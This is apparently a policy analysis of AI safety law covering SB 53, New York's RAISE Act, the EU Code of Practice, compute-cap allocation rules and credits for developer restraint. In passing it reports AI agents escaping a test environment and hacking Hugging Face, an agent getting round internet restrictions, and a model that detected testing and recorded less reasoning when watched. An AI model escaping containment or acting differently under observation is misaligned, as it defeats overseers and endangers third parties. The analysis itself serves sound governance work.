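During a longer international pause, companies or countries might accumulate chips that they aren't allowed to use to improve AI. AI Futures Project thinks progress could then be very fast if the pause agreement collapsed. Stored training data would increase this risk, because developers could start large training runs without first generating the data.

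A pause with no advance notice would leave companies little time to prepare. AI Futures Project believes the US government could impose one with almost no setup, but recommends trial runs and agreements with auditors to make a pause more effective and less costly. Companies would see those preparations and could start storing data.

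## How voluntary safety practice becomes a legal standard

Some laws set their baseline by what companies already do about safety. If a developer tests its models more carefully than it has to, the law may later require it to keep doing so while its rivals escape the duty. Or the law may require the same tests of the whole industry, so that rivals have to pay for testing the developer has already paid for.

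### Bound by its own promises

California's SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. Its main duties fall on companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ FLOP and that had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the law's text in the AGORA database of AI laws, requires such a company to publish a "frontier AI framework" and comply with it. The framework describes how the company manages catastrophic risks, meaning risks of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage.

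Every framework has to cover the same ten subjects, including how the company decides that a model is dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside testers, and how it protects the model's weights from theft. The company chooses most of the content, though. For example, it has to describe how it uses outside testers, but it could choose to use them rarely.

Suppose developer A's framework promises that two outside groups will test whether each new model can help with biological weapons before it is released. Developer B's framework says that B will consider outside testing where appropriate. Both then rush out a model without outside tests. A has broken its framework, but B probably hasn't. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* sets A's penalty at up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity.

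New York's RAISE Act imposes almost the same duty. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The table compares California's law with the amended text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
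|---|---|---|
| Content of the framework | How the developer "approaches" ten subjects | "In detail", how it "handles" the same ten |
| Changes to the framework | Publish within 30 days, with reasons | Publish within 30 days, with reasons |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Who can sue for the penalty | Attorney General only | Attorney General only |
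| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours |

The words "in detail" might make B's vague wording harder to defend in New York. B must still meet the duties that don't depend on promises, such as reporting incidents and publishing a report with each new model. But those duties are fairly narrow. Most of the incidents that California requires developers to report involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, so an attack by an AI system that hurt nobody might not have to be reported.

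Both laws also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith. This again affects companies that say more to a greater extent, because they make more claims that could turn out to be wrong.

A company that regrets a promise can withdraw it. Company A could replace its sentence about outside tests with Company B's, publish the new version and give its reasons. That would be embarrassing but apparently lawful, so the extra legal risk lasts only as long as the company keeps the promise in its framework.

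The penalties are also too small to matter much by themselves. A million dollars is at most 0.2 per cent of a covered company's annual revenue. Legislators originally proposed larger penalties. A California Legislature analysis records a cut in the maximum from $10 million, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that New York's maximums were $10 million and $30 million before the amendment. If A thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of breaking a promise, and that the Attorney General would sue half the time, the expected penalty is at most $50,000, which would be a weak reason to drop a useful safety test.

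### The case against OpenAI

Older and broader laws may create a larger risk for companies that make safety promises. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over a July attack in which the company's AI agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. It alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran such experiments under strict control and constant oversight, but ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped.

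California wants a court to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up profits from practices the state considers risky, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). That could cost OpenAI far more than $1 million. OpenAI replied that the suit seemed to single it out for a problem every major AI developer had found.

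If OpenAI had given fewer assurances, the state would have less evidence for its claim that the company misled people. The nuisance claim, however, concerns the danger itself. In the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), the Attorney General's office calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" given how OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous. A company that had never published anything about safety could face the same accusation. So even if the state wins, other developers couldn't rely on silence alone to protect them from a similar suit.

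### Common practice as the floor

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 report from a Washington think tank, compared six state bills on frontier AI with the EU's rules and two sets of industry-backed commitments. The strictest bills failed, and the more modest ones that became law mirrored what the industry was already doing. SB 53 contains a finding that the major developers had voluntarily made frameworks "an industry best practice" but that not all developers were reporting enough, and New York's legislators used nearly the same words.

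The earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. None of the newer bills from California, Illinois, Michigan or New York has that requirement. Earlier versions of both SB 53 and the RAISE Act required outside testing, but legislators removed the requirement. Illinois kept it in a bill it approved in 2026.

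CSIS thinks the laws and the companies' voluntary practices developed together, because the same companies, researchers and campaigners took part in every discussion. Twenty AI companies agreed to publish safety frameworks at a government summit in Seoul in May 2024, more than a year before California required them to. Some of the voluntary practices that legislators wrote into law were therefore themselves a response to governments.

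Such a floor helps the company that moved first, but it can't be much higher than what most of the industry accepts. CSIS calls the shared measures a "minimum common denominator". It cites the Future of Life Institute's 2025 AI Safety Index, which found that only three of seven companies reported substantive tests for dangerous abilities linked to large-scale risks such as bioterrorism. A law that required only what most of the seven were doing would leave those tests out.

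Shared minimum requirements could also become a maximum. CSIS suggests that the state laws could be a blueprint for a federal law that replaces them. Such a law could stop states from requiring more than the industry was doing when Congress voted. Amodei, quoted by thezvi, wants a federal law that mainly sets a minimum and leaves states free to go further in most areas.

Access for outside evaluators seems to be following this route now. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to giving them ongoing access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI then made the same commitment. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement, advocated similar steps across the industry, and by November Amodei was proposing that a law require them. But thezvi reports that neither company was giving evaluators the full access it had promised, partly because both had trade secrets to protect. A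 law requiring the promised access would make other developers do more than either company does today. The promise will have much less effect on the law if legislators require only the access that evaluators now get.

### The European Code and the state of the art

The EU's AI Act describes the duties of developers of the most powerful models only in broad terms. The Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, published in July 2025, gives the details. Companies don't have to sign the Code, but those that do can rely on it to show that they comply with the Act. Others have to show compliance some other way.

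The Code often asks for methods that are at least "state of the art", whereas California asks companies how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices". Suppose one developer finds a much better way to detect a model that hides its abilities during tests. A consensus standard lets its rivals wait until most of the industry has adopted the method, while a state-of-the-art standard may require them to use it as soon as it is known to work. Neither standard places an extra duty on the developer that invented it.

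Signing the Code can also reduce a company's fines, because the European Commission has to take commitments made under the Code into account when it sets a fine under the Act. In California, by contrast, a promise in a framework only exposes the company to a fine if it breaks the promise.

### Tugboats without radios

In negligence cases, judges and juries ask whether a company took reasonable care. Common practice in the industry is evidence of reasonable care, but it doesn't settle the question. The classic American case is *The T.J. Hooper*. In 1928 two coal barges sank in a storm off New Jersey. The tugs pulling them had no working radio receivers, so their crews missed forecasts that had sent other tugs to shelter. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time. A federal appeals court still held the owner liable in 1932, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an obvious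 precaution.

The tugs with radios helped to prove the case, since they showed that the precaution was available and worked. An AI developer that adopts a safeguard early can similarly provide evidence against rivals that lack it. Suppose a monitoring system costs $2 million and lowers the chance of a $500 million accident by one percentage point. It prevents $5 million of expected harm, so a court that weighed the costs and benefits would probably expect a careful developer to have it. A defendant can plausibly call such a system impractical or too expensive if nobody has built one, but that defence is much weaker once a competitor is using one.

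American courts generally accept a company's own safety rules as evidence against it, but many hold that breaking an internal rule isn't enough to prove negligence, partly because companies would otherwise be better off having no rules. SB 53 is stricter, because a company violates the law by breaking its own safety framework.

Developers would still face this liability under Amodei's proposals for a federal law. He argues that complying with AI legislation shouldn't by itself protect a company from a negligence claim. That seems right if the legislation mostly records common practice, since otherwise companies could escape liability for omitting precautions that their whole industry had been slow to adopt.

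### The best-performing 12 per cent

The US rule on toxic air pollution also starts from existing practice, but uses only the best performers. Under the Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency groups similar plants and averages the emissions of the best-performing 12 per cent. Existing plants in the group must do at least as well as that average, usually within three years. A new plant must match the best-controlled similar plant. The agency can set stricter limits than these, but not weaker ones.

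In a hypothetical group of 50 plants, the best 12 per cent are six plants, which emit 2, 3, 3, 4, 4 and 8 units of a pollutant per tonne of product. Their average, 4, becomes the limit for everyone. If the dirtiest of the six had cut its emissions from 8 to 2 in time to count, the limit would have been 3. That plant's owner would have complied easily, and most of the cost would have fallen on dirtier plants.

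The plant that went down to 2 could stay there, whereas a percentage cut from last year's emissions would make it go lower. The best-performer rule can still create bad incentives. A company that owns one of the six best plants and several dirty ones might avoid improving the good plant, because any improvement there could tighten the limit for the others.

Congress excluded plants that had first reached the lowest achievable emission rate within 18 months before the agency proposed the standard or within 30 months before it issued the standard, whichever was later. The newest improvements therefore don't immediately set the limit for everyone. If an AI law had a similar exclusion, a safeguard that one company adopted in November 2026 wouldn't count towards a floor proposed in 2027.

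The method is hard to transfer to AI because there are so few developers. For groups of fewer than 30 plants, the Clean Air Act uses the best five instead of the best 12 per cent. Five companies would be most of the seven in the AI Safety Index. Substantive testing for dangerous abilities might narrowly qualify for the floor, because the three companies that do it would be a majority of the five. If the best 12 per cent were used instead, the floor would be based on the single best company, which could then set the law for its competitors by adopting whatever it found easy.

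Regulators would also have to decide what "best" means. One developer may have the best protection for its weights and another the best tests. A rule that took the best of each could require a combination that no company has ever used. Factory owners have made the same complaint about limits the agency set separately for each pollutant.

### When a rival's model sets the reference

Under the rules described so far, a careful company raises the standard or leaves it unchanged, but a test of marginal risk can lower it. The test measures the risk a model adds to that already posed by other available models, no matter who released them.

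One careless release can lower the standard for every company. Suppose four careful companies each have a model that could help with a serious attack, and none will release a model that adds more than 0.5 percentage points to the yearly chance of one. With weak safeguards, the first model released would add three points, so all four companies need strong safeguards. Then a careless rival releases an equally capable model with no safeguards, which adds four points. Because attackers can now use that model, a weakly protected model from a careful company would add only 0.4 points. All four companies can now meet their own limit with weak safeguards, and together they add 1.6 points. If strong safeguards would have kept each company's increase to 0.05 points, the total would have been 0.2.

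Each company would be right that its own model added little risk beyond that of existing models. But once weak safeguards are normal, a law based on common practice would make them the minimum requirement. If a company with weak safeguards had published its model's weights, nobody could recall the copies, and the baseline for judging new models might never return to its earlier level.

OpenAI added a clause of this kind when it updated its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. Under the clause, OpenAI might relax its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them (Rodriguez, 2026). It must first rigorously confirm that the competitor has done this, and judge that weaker safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

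These conditions rule out the crudest race to the bottom, in which each company sets its safeguards slightly below the last company's. They would still let every careful company weaken its safeguards to just above the worst company's. The company that would benefit from weaker safeguards also decides whether the conditions are met.

Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy. In the earlier version, the company had pledged to pause development if it couldn't make its models safe enough. Semafor reported, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. If the two leading companies are a month apart and both follow such a policy, neither has to pause, even if both are very worried about safety.

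The developers argue that a pause by one company may not make anyone safer. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose the ability to do useful safety research. A similar justification for OpenAI's clause is that strong safeguards annoy legitimate users and achieve little if an attacker can get the same help elsewhere.

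This argument is good for misuse, because an attacker needs only one model and will choose the least protected, but it is poor for accidents. If a rival's agents are likely to escape and hack into other companies, it is no less harmful when OpenAI's agents do the same, and the two risks add up. A clause about marginal risk should therefore apply only to harms for which one model can substitute for another, and the attack on Hugging Face wasn't one of them.

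### Limits on the comparison

The EU's Code of Practice also compares new models with existing ones, but it is much stricter about which existing models can be used for comparison. A signatory must normally have outside evaluators test its model. According to CSIS, the signatory may skip this if the model is similar to one that counts as safe enough, or if it can't find qualified experts. Industry objected that the requirement went beyond the AI Act, while Yoshua Bengio, who led the working group on reducing technical risks, insisted that companies shouldn't "grade their own homework".

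Under the Code, the company first has to identify a safe reference model. This must either have gone through the Code's full risk assessment, with an acceptable result, or have been on the market before the Code came out. The company must know enough about the model to make a proper comparison and have no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. The company then has to show, for each risk, that its new model

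- creates no materially different way for the harm to happen,
- scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin, and
- has no known difference in design, abilities or safeguards that would increase the risk.

A careless competitor's model will rarely qualify as a reference, because its risks may be plainly unacceptable and outsiders usually know too little about a closed model to compare it with their own. So most companies will use one of their own older models. The benchmark condition also excludes nearly every new frontier model, since developers release such models for their higher scores. The rule is weaker for models from before July 2025, which can serve as references without a full assessment, but this matters less as newer models surpass them.

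California's legislators dealt with the problem in their definition of catastrophic risk, which excludes dangerous information that a model provides if the same information is publicly available "from a source other than a foundation model". A developer can therefore cite a textbook as the other source, but not a rival's chatbot. New York's definition has the same wording.

But this doesn't stop a company from writing a marginal-risk clause into its framework. If OpenAI lowered its safeguards because a competitor had none, and met all its own conditions for doing so, it would be following its framework. The Attorney General could hardly fine it for that, because under SB 53 the state enforces a company's framework as written, including its exceptions.

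### The restraint of 2026

In 2026, no AI law required a company to stop training, but OpenAI and Anthropic both held something back. Their actions give some idea of how much restraint a law based on voluntary practice would require.

OpenAI has twice paused work after something went wrong, both times saying it wanted to improve its safeguards. After the attack on Hugging Face, it stopped one type of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra* (2026). In September, it stopped work on its most capable models after an agent got round its internet restrictions, the Press Trust of India reported.

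Rodriguez calls the summer pause expensive and admirable, but she is less impressed by how it ended. OpenAI's new model, Astra, detected about half the time that it was being tested, and it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that somebody was reading it. According to Rodriguez, the testers told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. A law that copied this practice would require a company to pause after an incident but not to resolve the testers' doubts before resuming.

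Anthropic acted without an incident on that scale. Amodei had given two reasons in September: AI was advancing much faster because companies were using it to build the next models, and he thought a more capable group of agents that behaved as badly as OpenAI's could cause catastrophic damage. He wrote that every frontier company should act as if the attack on Hugging Face had happened to it. At the end of November, Anthropic postponed its next pre-training run by six weeks. It also adopted, "as an experiment", a 14-day waiting period before using a new frontier model to improve later ones.

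Critics think both steps are very small. Lifland estimates, as described earlier, that the postponement gains a few days and the wait a few weeks. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) uses a simpler calculation. He assumes that six generations of models remain before Anthropic can no longer stop its own AI, and that all progress stops during each 14-day wait, which gives 6 × 14 = 84 days. He calls both assumptions optimistic, so he considers 84 days an overestimate.

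In September Amodei wrote that an extra year or two, if developers used it well, could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong. Even Häggström's 84 days are less than a quarter of a year. Lifland still sees some value in the 14-day wait as practice, since a company that has tried it will know more about how to run a longer one.

Amodei proposes a legal wait of 60 to 90 days, four to six times as long as Anthropic's own voluntary wait. By Häggström's method, the legal wait would gain 360 to 540 days over six generations, far more than the two to five months in Lifland's estimates.

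The gap is easy to explain if Anthropic loses customers or research time by waiting while its rivals do not. Amodei presents the 14 days as a small first step and wants the rest to apply to everyone. Häggström rejects this reasoning because he thinks a company that may be on course to destroy the world should take any delay it can get, whatever its competitors do.

The difference between the two numbers shows the risk of using common practice as a legal minimum. If legislators required what the most cautious developer was doing in December 2026, they would write 14 days into the law, which the developer itself has told them isn't enough.

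A common waiting period wouldn't penalise Anthropic for starting early, but its position under SB 53 is less clear. If Anthropic added its 14-day wait to its published framework as a way of managing catastrophic risk, using a new model on day ten could violate the law. Amodei says Anthropic hopes to formalise its voluntary steps over time, but he calls the wait an experiment, which leaves room to end it.

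### Have companies promised less?

SB 53 gives companies a reason to avoid specific promises, because the state can enforce those but not vague ones. It is harder to tell whether any company has behaved differently as a result.

The most direct sign is the Frontier Compliance Framework, which Anthropic wrote for the California law and keeps separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. thezvi takes this to show that the company will make one submission for the law and a different one "for real". If the legal document promises less, Anthropic has limited its legal exposure without giving up its wider ambitions. But a company might also write a separate document because the law lists ten subjects and its own policy is organized differently. Distinguishing these explanations would require comparing the two documents promise by promise.

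Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect. That timing also looks suspicious, but the company gave competition as its reason, and a possible fine of $1 million is tiny beside the cost of stopping development. OpenAI added its marginal-risk clause in April 2025, five months before SB 53 became law, so companies were loosening their promises before California could fine them for breaking them.

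Since September 2026, the leading developers have promised more. They have invited in outside evaluators, and Anthropic has added its waiting period. OpenAI, which opposed California's earlier attempt at a frontier AI law in 2024, has asked the state to strengthen SB 53. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI wants the law to require monitoring of models during training and testing for attempts to get past another company's security. OpenAI has to do this monitoring anyway because it has had such an incident, and a common duty would make its rivals pay for it too.

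The worry could still be right. Anthropic announced its new commitment in an essay, where it is easier to abandon than in a framework the state enforces. A company afraid of legal exposure might do that, but so might one that wanted to try out a commitment before making it permanent.

Legal exposure arguably makes companies promise less, and one or two facts fit this argument, but there is no good evidence that it has happened. The lawsuit against OpenAI could change this, because the possible loss is much larger than a fine under SB 53. Companies must publish and justify every material change to their frameworks, so researchers can see whether firm commitments become vague after the case or after New York's law takes effect in January. They would also have to check what companies say elsewhere, since a promise removed from a framework may reappear in a blog post.

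## Rules that protect companies which hold back early

If the law divides the cap by year 2 use, company A gets 45 units. It would have got 64.3 if it had kept its research at 100 units instead of cutting to 60. Lawmakers can reduce or remove that loss, but under a fixed cap every extra unit for A comes from B or C.

Several people in the industry want this kind of protection. One of the Institute for Progress's five tests for near-term AI policy is to "avoid systematically disadvantaging more cautious companies and countries". The institute was responding to a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to help develop ways of slowing automated AI research. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, repeats the test, but none of its recommendations is a rule for dividing compute.

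Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI made a similar appeal on 30 November. They complained that their company was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). They want shared standards, and Infobae's *OpenAI sobre la superinteligencia* (2026) reports they accept that applying them would take some judgement. A shared standard would stop a cautious company from falling further behind, but it wouldn't return what the company had already given up.

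Past restraint matters even under the institute's own plan, which would give companies incentives to move people and compute from the riskiest research to safety work or serving customers once AI research passed a danger threshold. Anthropic has already moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety and security, and is moving more than 100 others, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). If a law then required every company to move a quarter of its remaining capabilities staff, Anthropic would lose out by having started early, just as it would under a percentage cut in compute. Setting the same maximum share of staff who can work on capabilities at every company would avoid this.

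For compute, the main remedies give these results in the three-company example:

| Rule for dividing 180 units | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use in year 2 | 45 | 105 | 30 |
| Use in year 1 | 81.8 | 81.8 | 16.4 |
| Higher of years 1 and 2 | 64.3 | 90 | 25.7 |
| 20 units reserved for A, the rest by use in year 2 | 60 | 93.3 | 26.7 |

### A reference period before the announcement

If the law counts only what companies used before anyone announced a limit, neither restraint nor growth after the announcement can change a company's allowance. Basing allowances on year 1 instead of year 2 gives A 36.8 more units, of which 23.2 come from B and 13.6 from C. So this remedy protects the cautious company partly at the expense of the newcomer, which loses almost half its allowance.

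A baseline set in earlier years also requires records from those years that a regulator can trust. Congress had such records when it based sulphur dioxide allowances on past years, but AI companies would have to reconstruct theirs.

Lawmakers would also have to decide which date counts as the announcement. The employees' letter came out in July 2026, Amodei's first essay on slowing down in September, and OpenAI's proposal in November. A company that grew quickly that autumn will argue for the latest date, and one that held back will argue for the earliest. If lawmakers based allowances on the twelve months to June 2026, the pauses later that year would not reduce any company's allowance. Proposals for a compute cap go back to at least 2023, but few companies then probably thought a cap was likely enough to change their plans.

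An early reference period doesn't reward restraint. A gets 81.8 units whether it cuts to 60 in year 2 or grows to 140. If A had already been holding back in year 1, this baseline would hurt it just as Kyoto's hurt Japan.

A government could announce the reference period years before it had a law that used it. The announcement would cost almost nothing, and companies that believed it would have no further reason to inflate their compute use. But they would have to believe that the next government would keep the same period, and if the law passed five years later, companies that had grown since then would find the period unreasonable.

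### The best year of several

Lawmakers can instead let each company use its highest year. A then counts 100 units, B counts 140 and C counts 40, for a total of 280. Scaling these amounts down to fit the cap gives A 64.3 units, B 90 and C 25.7.

A receives 64.3 units, the same as if it had stayed at 100 in year 2. The rule thus removes the whole penalty for cutting, and C loses much less than it does under the year 1 baseline. But the rule doesn't compensate a company for growth it gave up. If A had grown to 140 like B, it would have received 78.8 units. In an industry whose compute grows several-fold each year, a cautious company may increase its compute every year, but by less than its rivals do. Its highest year is then its latest, so the rule doesn't help it.

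The rule is also easy to abuse, because one high year is enough to raise a company's allowance. Suppose B brings 20 units of research forward from year 3 to year 2. Its total for the two years stays the same, but its best year is now 160 units and its allowance rises from 90 to 96. A frontier developer that does one or two large training runs a year could do this by changing the start date of one run.

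Averaging several high years makes this harder. The EPA's Cross-State Air Pollution Rule of 2011 based power stations' allowances on the average of their three highest years of fuel use out of five. Under a rule like that, B would have to inflate its use for three years to get the full benefit. But AI companies grow so fast that a three-year average would mostly reflect how old they are.

The best-year rule also works badly without a cap. If lawmakers told each company to cut a quarter from its best year, the three companies could use 75, 105 and 30 units. The total would be 210 instead of 180, and A could increase its research by a quarter under a rule meant to reduce it.

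### Credits for early cuts

Lawmakers can also keep the year 2 baseline and add an early-action credit. If the regulator reserves 20 of the 180 units for A and divides the other 160 in proportion to year 2 use, A gets 60, which happens to equal its year 2 use. B gets 11.7 fewer units than it would without the credit, and C gets 3.3 fewer.

A is still slightly worse off than if it had never cut. A reserve of 25.7 units would make up the whole difference. With a larger reserve, A would gain allowances by cutting. Lawmakers might want that, but it would also give companies a reason to use too much in one year so that they could cut in the next.

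The regulator has to fix the size of the reserve in advance, or credits will either push the total over the cap or use up everyone's ordinary allowances. It also has to decide who qualifies. Suppose B says it had planned to use 200 units in year 2 and restrained itself to 140. If the regulator believes this, it counts 40 units of restraint from A and 60 from B and splits the reserve in that proportion, so A gets 8 units of credit and B gets 12. Their totals come to 48 and 105.3, while C gets 26.7. B now has slightly more than it would have had without any credits, and the gains of A and B come entirely out of C's allowance.

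### Toxic air pollution and greenhouse gases

Congress added an early-reductions programme to the Clean Air Act in 1990. A plant that cut its toxic emissions by 90 per cent (95 per cent for toxic particles) before the EPA proposed a standard for its industry could get six extra years to comply, as long as it kept emissions at the reduced level in the meantime. A plant could also qualify by making a binding commitment before the proposal and completing the cut before 1994.

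Suppose a plant emits 100 tonnes a year, cuts to 10 tonnes four years before the deadline, and then faces a standard of 2 tonnes. The early cut prevents 360 tonnes of pollution before the deadline, while the six-year extension allows 48 tonnes more after it. The public gets 312 tonnes less pollution overall, and the owner can delay the last and most expensive part of the work.

The programme dealt with false claims by measuring the cut from actual emissions, normally in 1987 or later, so nobody had to estimate what the plant would have emitted otherwise. It also rejected any base year in which emissions were artificially high. But few plants seem to have joined. A 90 per cent cut is a lot to ask of an owner who doesn't yet know what the standard will require, and an owner who cut emissions by 80 per cent got nothing from the programme.

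Extra time to comply would suit rules on AI safeguards better than limits on compute. A law could let a company that had already run a strict testing programme for two years keep using it for a while after a new standard took effect. But AI safeguards become outdated faster than pollution filters. A six-year extension was tolerable for a chemical plant, but even one year might cover a whole generation of frontier models.

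In October 1998 Senators John Chafee, Connie Mack and Joseph Lieberman introduced a bill to reward companies that cut greenhouse gas emissions early. It would have let the government sign agreements giving those companies credits to use if the United States later limited emissions. Chafee introduced a revised version in 1999, and House members introduced their own bill. Congress passed none of these bills, so no company received credits.

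Some environmental groups thought companies would collect credits for cuts they would have made anyway. The credits would also have come out of a fixed national allowance under the Kyoto Protocol, leaving less for everyone who acted later. Opponents of Kyoto worried that companies that held credits would lobby for a limit on the country's emissions, because the credits would be worth money only if there was one. Supporters of an AI cap might like that effect, but their opponents in Congress would notice it too, as Kyoto's opponents did.

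### The model nobody trained

The main objection to credits for AI is that nobody can observe the model a company would otherwise have trained. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the technology blog Tech Trenches, makes this point about Anthropic's delayed training run. Outsiders never saw the original November date, they won't see the day training starts, and Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough to go ahead.

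The objection is weaker for a company like A, which went from a measured 100 units to a measured 60. Even then, the regulator can't tell whether A cut back because it was worried about safety or because it ran short of chips or money. The Clean Air Act gave credit for cuts regardless of motive, which is reasonable when the public wants the cut itself. Credits for plans that a company dropped are much harder to justify, because any company can make a plan.

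Dated public statements help a little to show that a company held back. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic had already disclosed the delay on 26 October in its S-1, the document it filed before selling shares to the public, which said the company had recently chosen to put off training a new base model "for more than a month". A false statement there carries legal risk, so the blog accepts that Anthropic did postpone something. The filing is better evidence than an essay, but it doesn't give the size of the postponed run, which a regulator would need to calculate a credit. UA.News reports that Amodei also acknowledges that smaller-scale research continued during the delay and made up for part of it.

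If companies earned credits for postponing plans, they would start announcing ambitious ones. A promise made in advance is easier to check. Suppose A had declared at the start of year 2 that it would use no more than 60 units. At the end of the year, the regulator would only have to check whether A had stayed within that limit, and it could measure the cut from A's recorded use of 100.

A company may not need compensation for a short delay. On the day Amodei announced the postponement, Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9 per cent, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Some of the rise probably came from index funds, which had to buy the stock that day. Still, investors don't seem to have regarded a six-week delay as a serious loss.

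Compute logs could show that A used 60 units and that its chips weren't secretly doing something else, but they can't show that A held back its progress. The evaluation group METR spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's research and found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had been rising at about 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI itself, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. A company could therefore keep its compute flat, collect a credit for restraint and still move towards more dangerous models faster than before.

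The logs also fail to record restraint. Amodei has said that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026 and probably gave up a good part of a several-month lead. Because the model was already trained, the wait would hardly appear in a log of training compute, so it would earn no credit even though it was longer than the six-week postponement.

Companies are also unwilling to publish such records. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute and training information as examples of what is too commercially sensitive to make public. A regulator could receive the logs in confidence, but it would need a way to check that they were complete. The Institute for Progress recommends building a fully verifiable data centre to develop the technology for this, which suggests that reliable checks are still far off.

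### What evaluators inside the company can prove

Anthropic lets outsiders see sensitive material and report their conclusions. In October 2026 it gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and access to internal systems. They may publish without prior approval, apart from limited redactions of information such as customer data and some details of model design, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*.

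Evaluators like these could find much better evidence of restraint than outsiders could. They might see that managers had approved a training run, reserved the chips and assigned the staff, but that the company then used the chips for something else. METR's earlier eleven-week study, which was separate from this programme, identified three recent internal models that Anthropic hadn't released and the months in which their training finished, which are the dates a waiting period or a cutoff would depend on.

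The same study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), also shows the limits of this evidence. It states at the outset that Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this made the work harder to check but defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That is a fair reason to keep the details from the public, but not from a regulator who has to decide whether Anthropic deserves units that would otherwise go to its competitors, who will also want to see the proof.

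People with access to the same private data can read it differently. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A credit for stopping below a capability threshold would run into this kind of disagreement.

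Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, says that six people cannot audit a frontier lab and will spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. He is probably right about a full safety audit, but checking whether a company kept to a compute limit it had announced is a much narrower job. Evaluators also can't do much to verify old plans, since a plan from early 2026 is now just a file that somebody at the company says is genuine.

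So a regulator could give credits to companies for cutting from a recorded level or for keeping a promise made in advance, and have evaluators check the records. It should probably reject claims based only on a decision not to train a model. Some companies that honestly held back would get nothing, but in the example this rule stops B from taking most of the reserve.

### What California's SB 813 offers

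A safe harbour protects companies that meet certain conditions from some legal claims. Lawmakers could use one to reward careful developers without changing anyone's allowance, and California came close to doing this.

The first version of SB 813, a bill on private AI auditors, offered developers civil immunity for harm caused by a model that an approved private body had certified (California Senate Judiciary Committee, 2025). The law firm Pillsbury described it as a defence against lawsuits over injuries and property damage, unless the harm came from intentional misconduct. A careless developer would therefore have been protected if its model was certified. The people it injured would have borne the losses, and developers would have looked for the most lenient certifier.

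Governor Newsom signed a very different law on 9 September 2026. According to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency has until 1 January 2028 to set the criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". Developers don't have to use one. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit done to a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Failing to meet such a standard doesn't by itself make a company liable.

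Participants therefore get evidence they can use in court, but no immunity. Suppose a developer passes an audit in 2028 and someone later uses its model to help attack a hospital. The developer can present the audit as a sign that it took care, and the hospital can argue that the audit missed the problem. A court might well have considered the audit even without the law. A bad audit could also count against the company that paid for it.

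SB 813 doesn't reward a company for training less or waiting longer. The bill's auditors may be its most useful contribution to proving restraint. They may charge market rates, but their pay can't depend on the result, and the company can't control them. A later law could have them check compute records. Amodei would presumably be content with the bill's lack of immunity, since he wants AI rules to leave ordinary liability alone. Zvi strongly supports that position in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

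### Why companies can't just agree on a baseline

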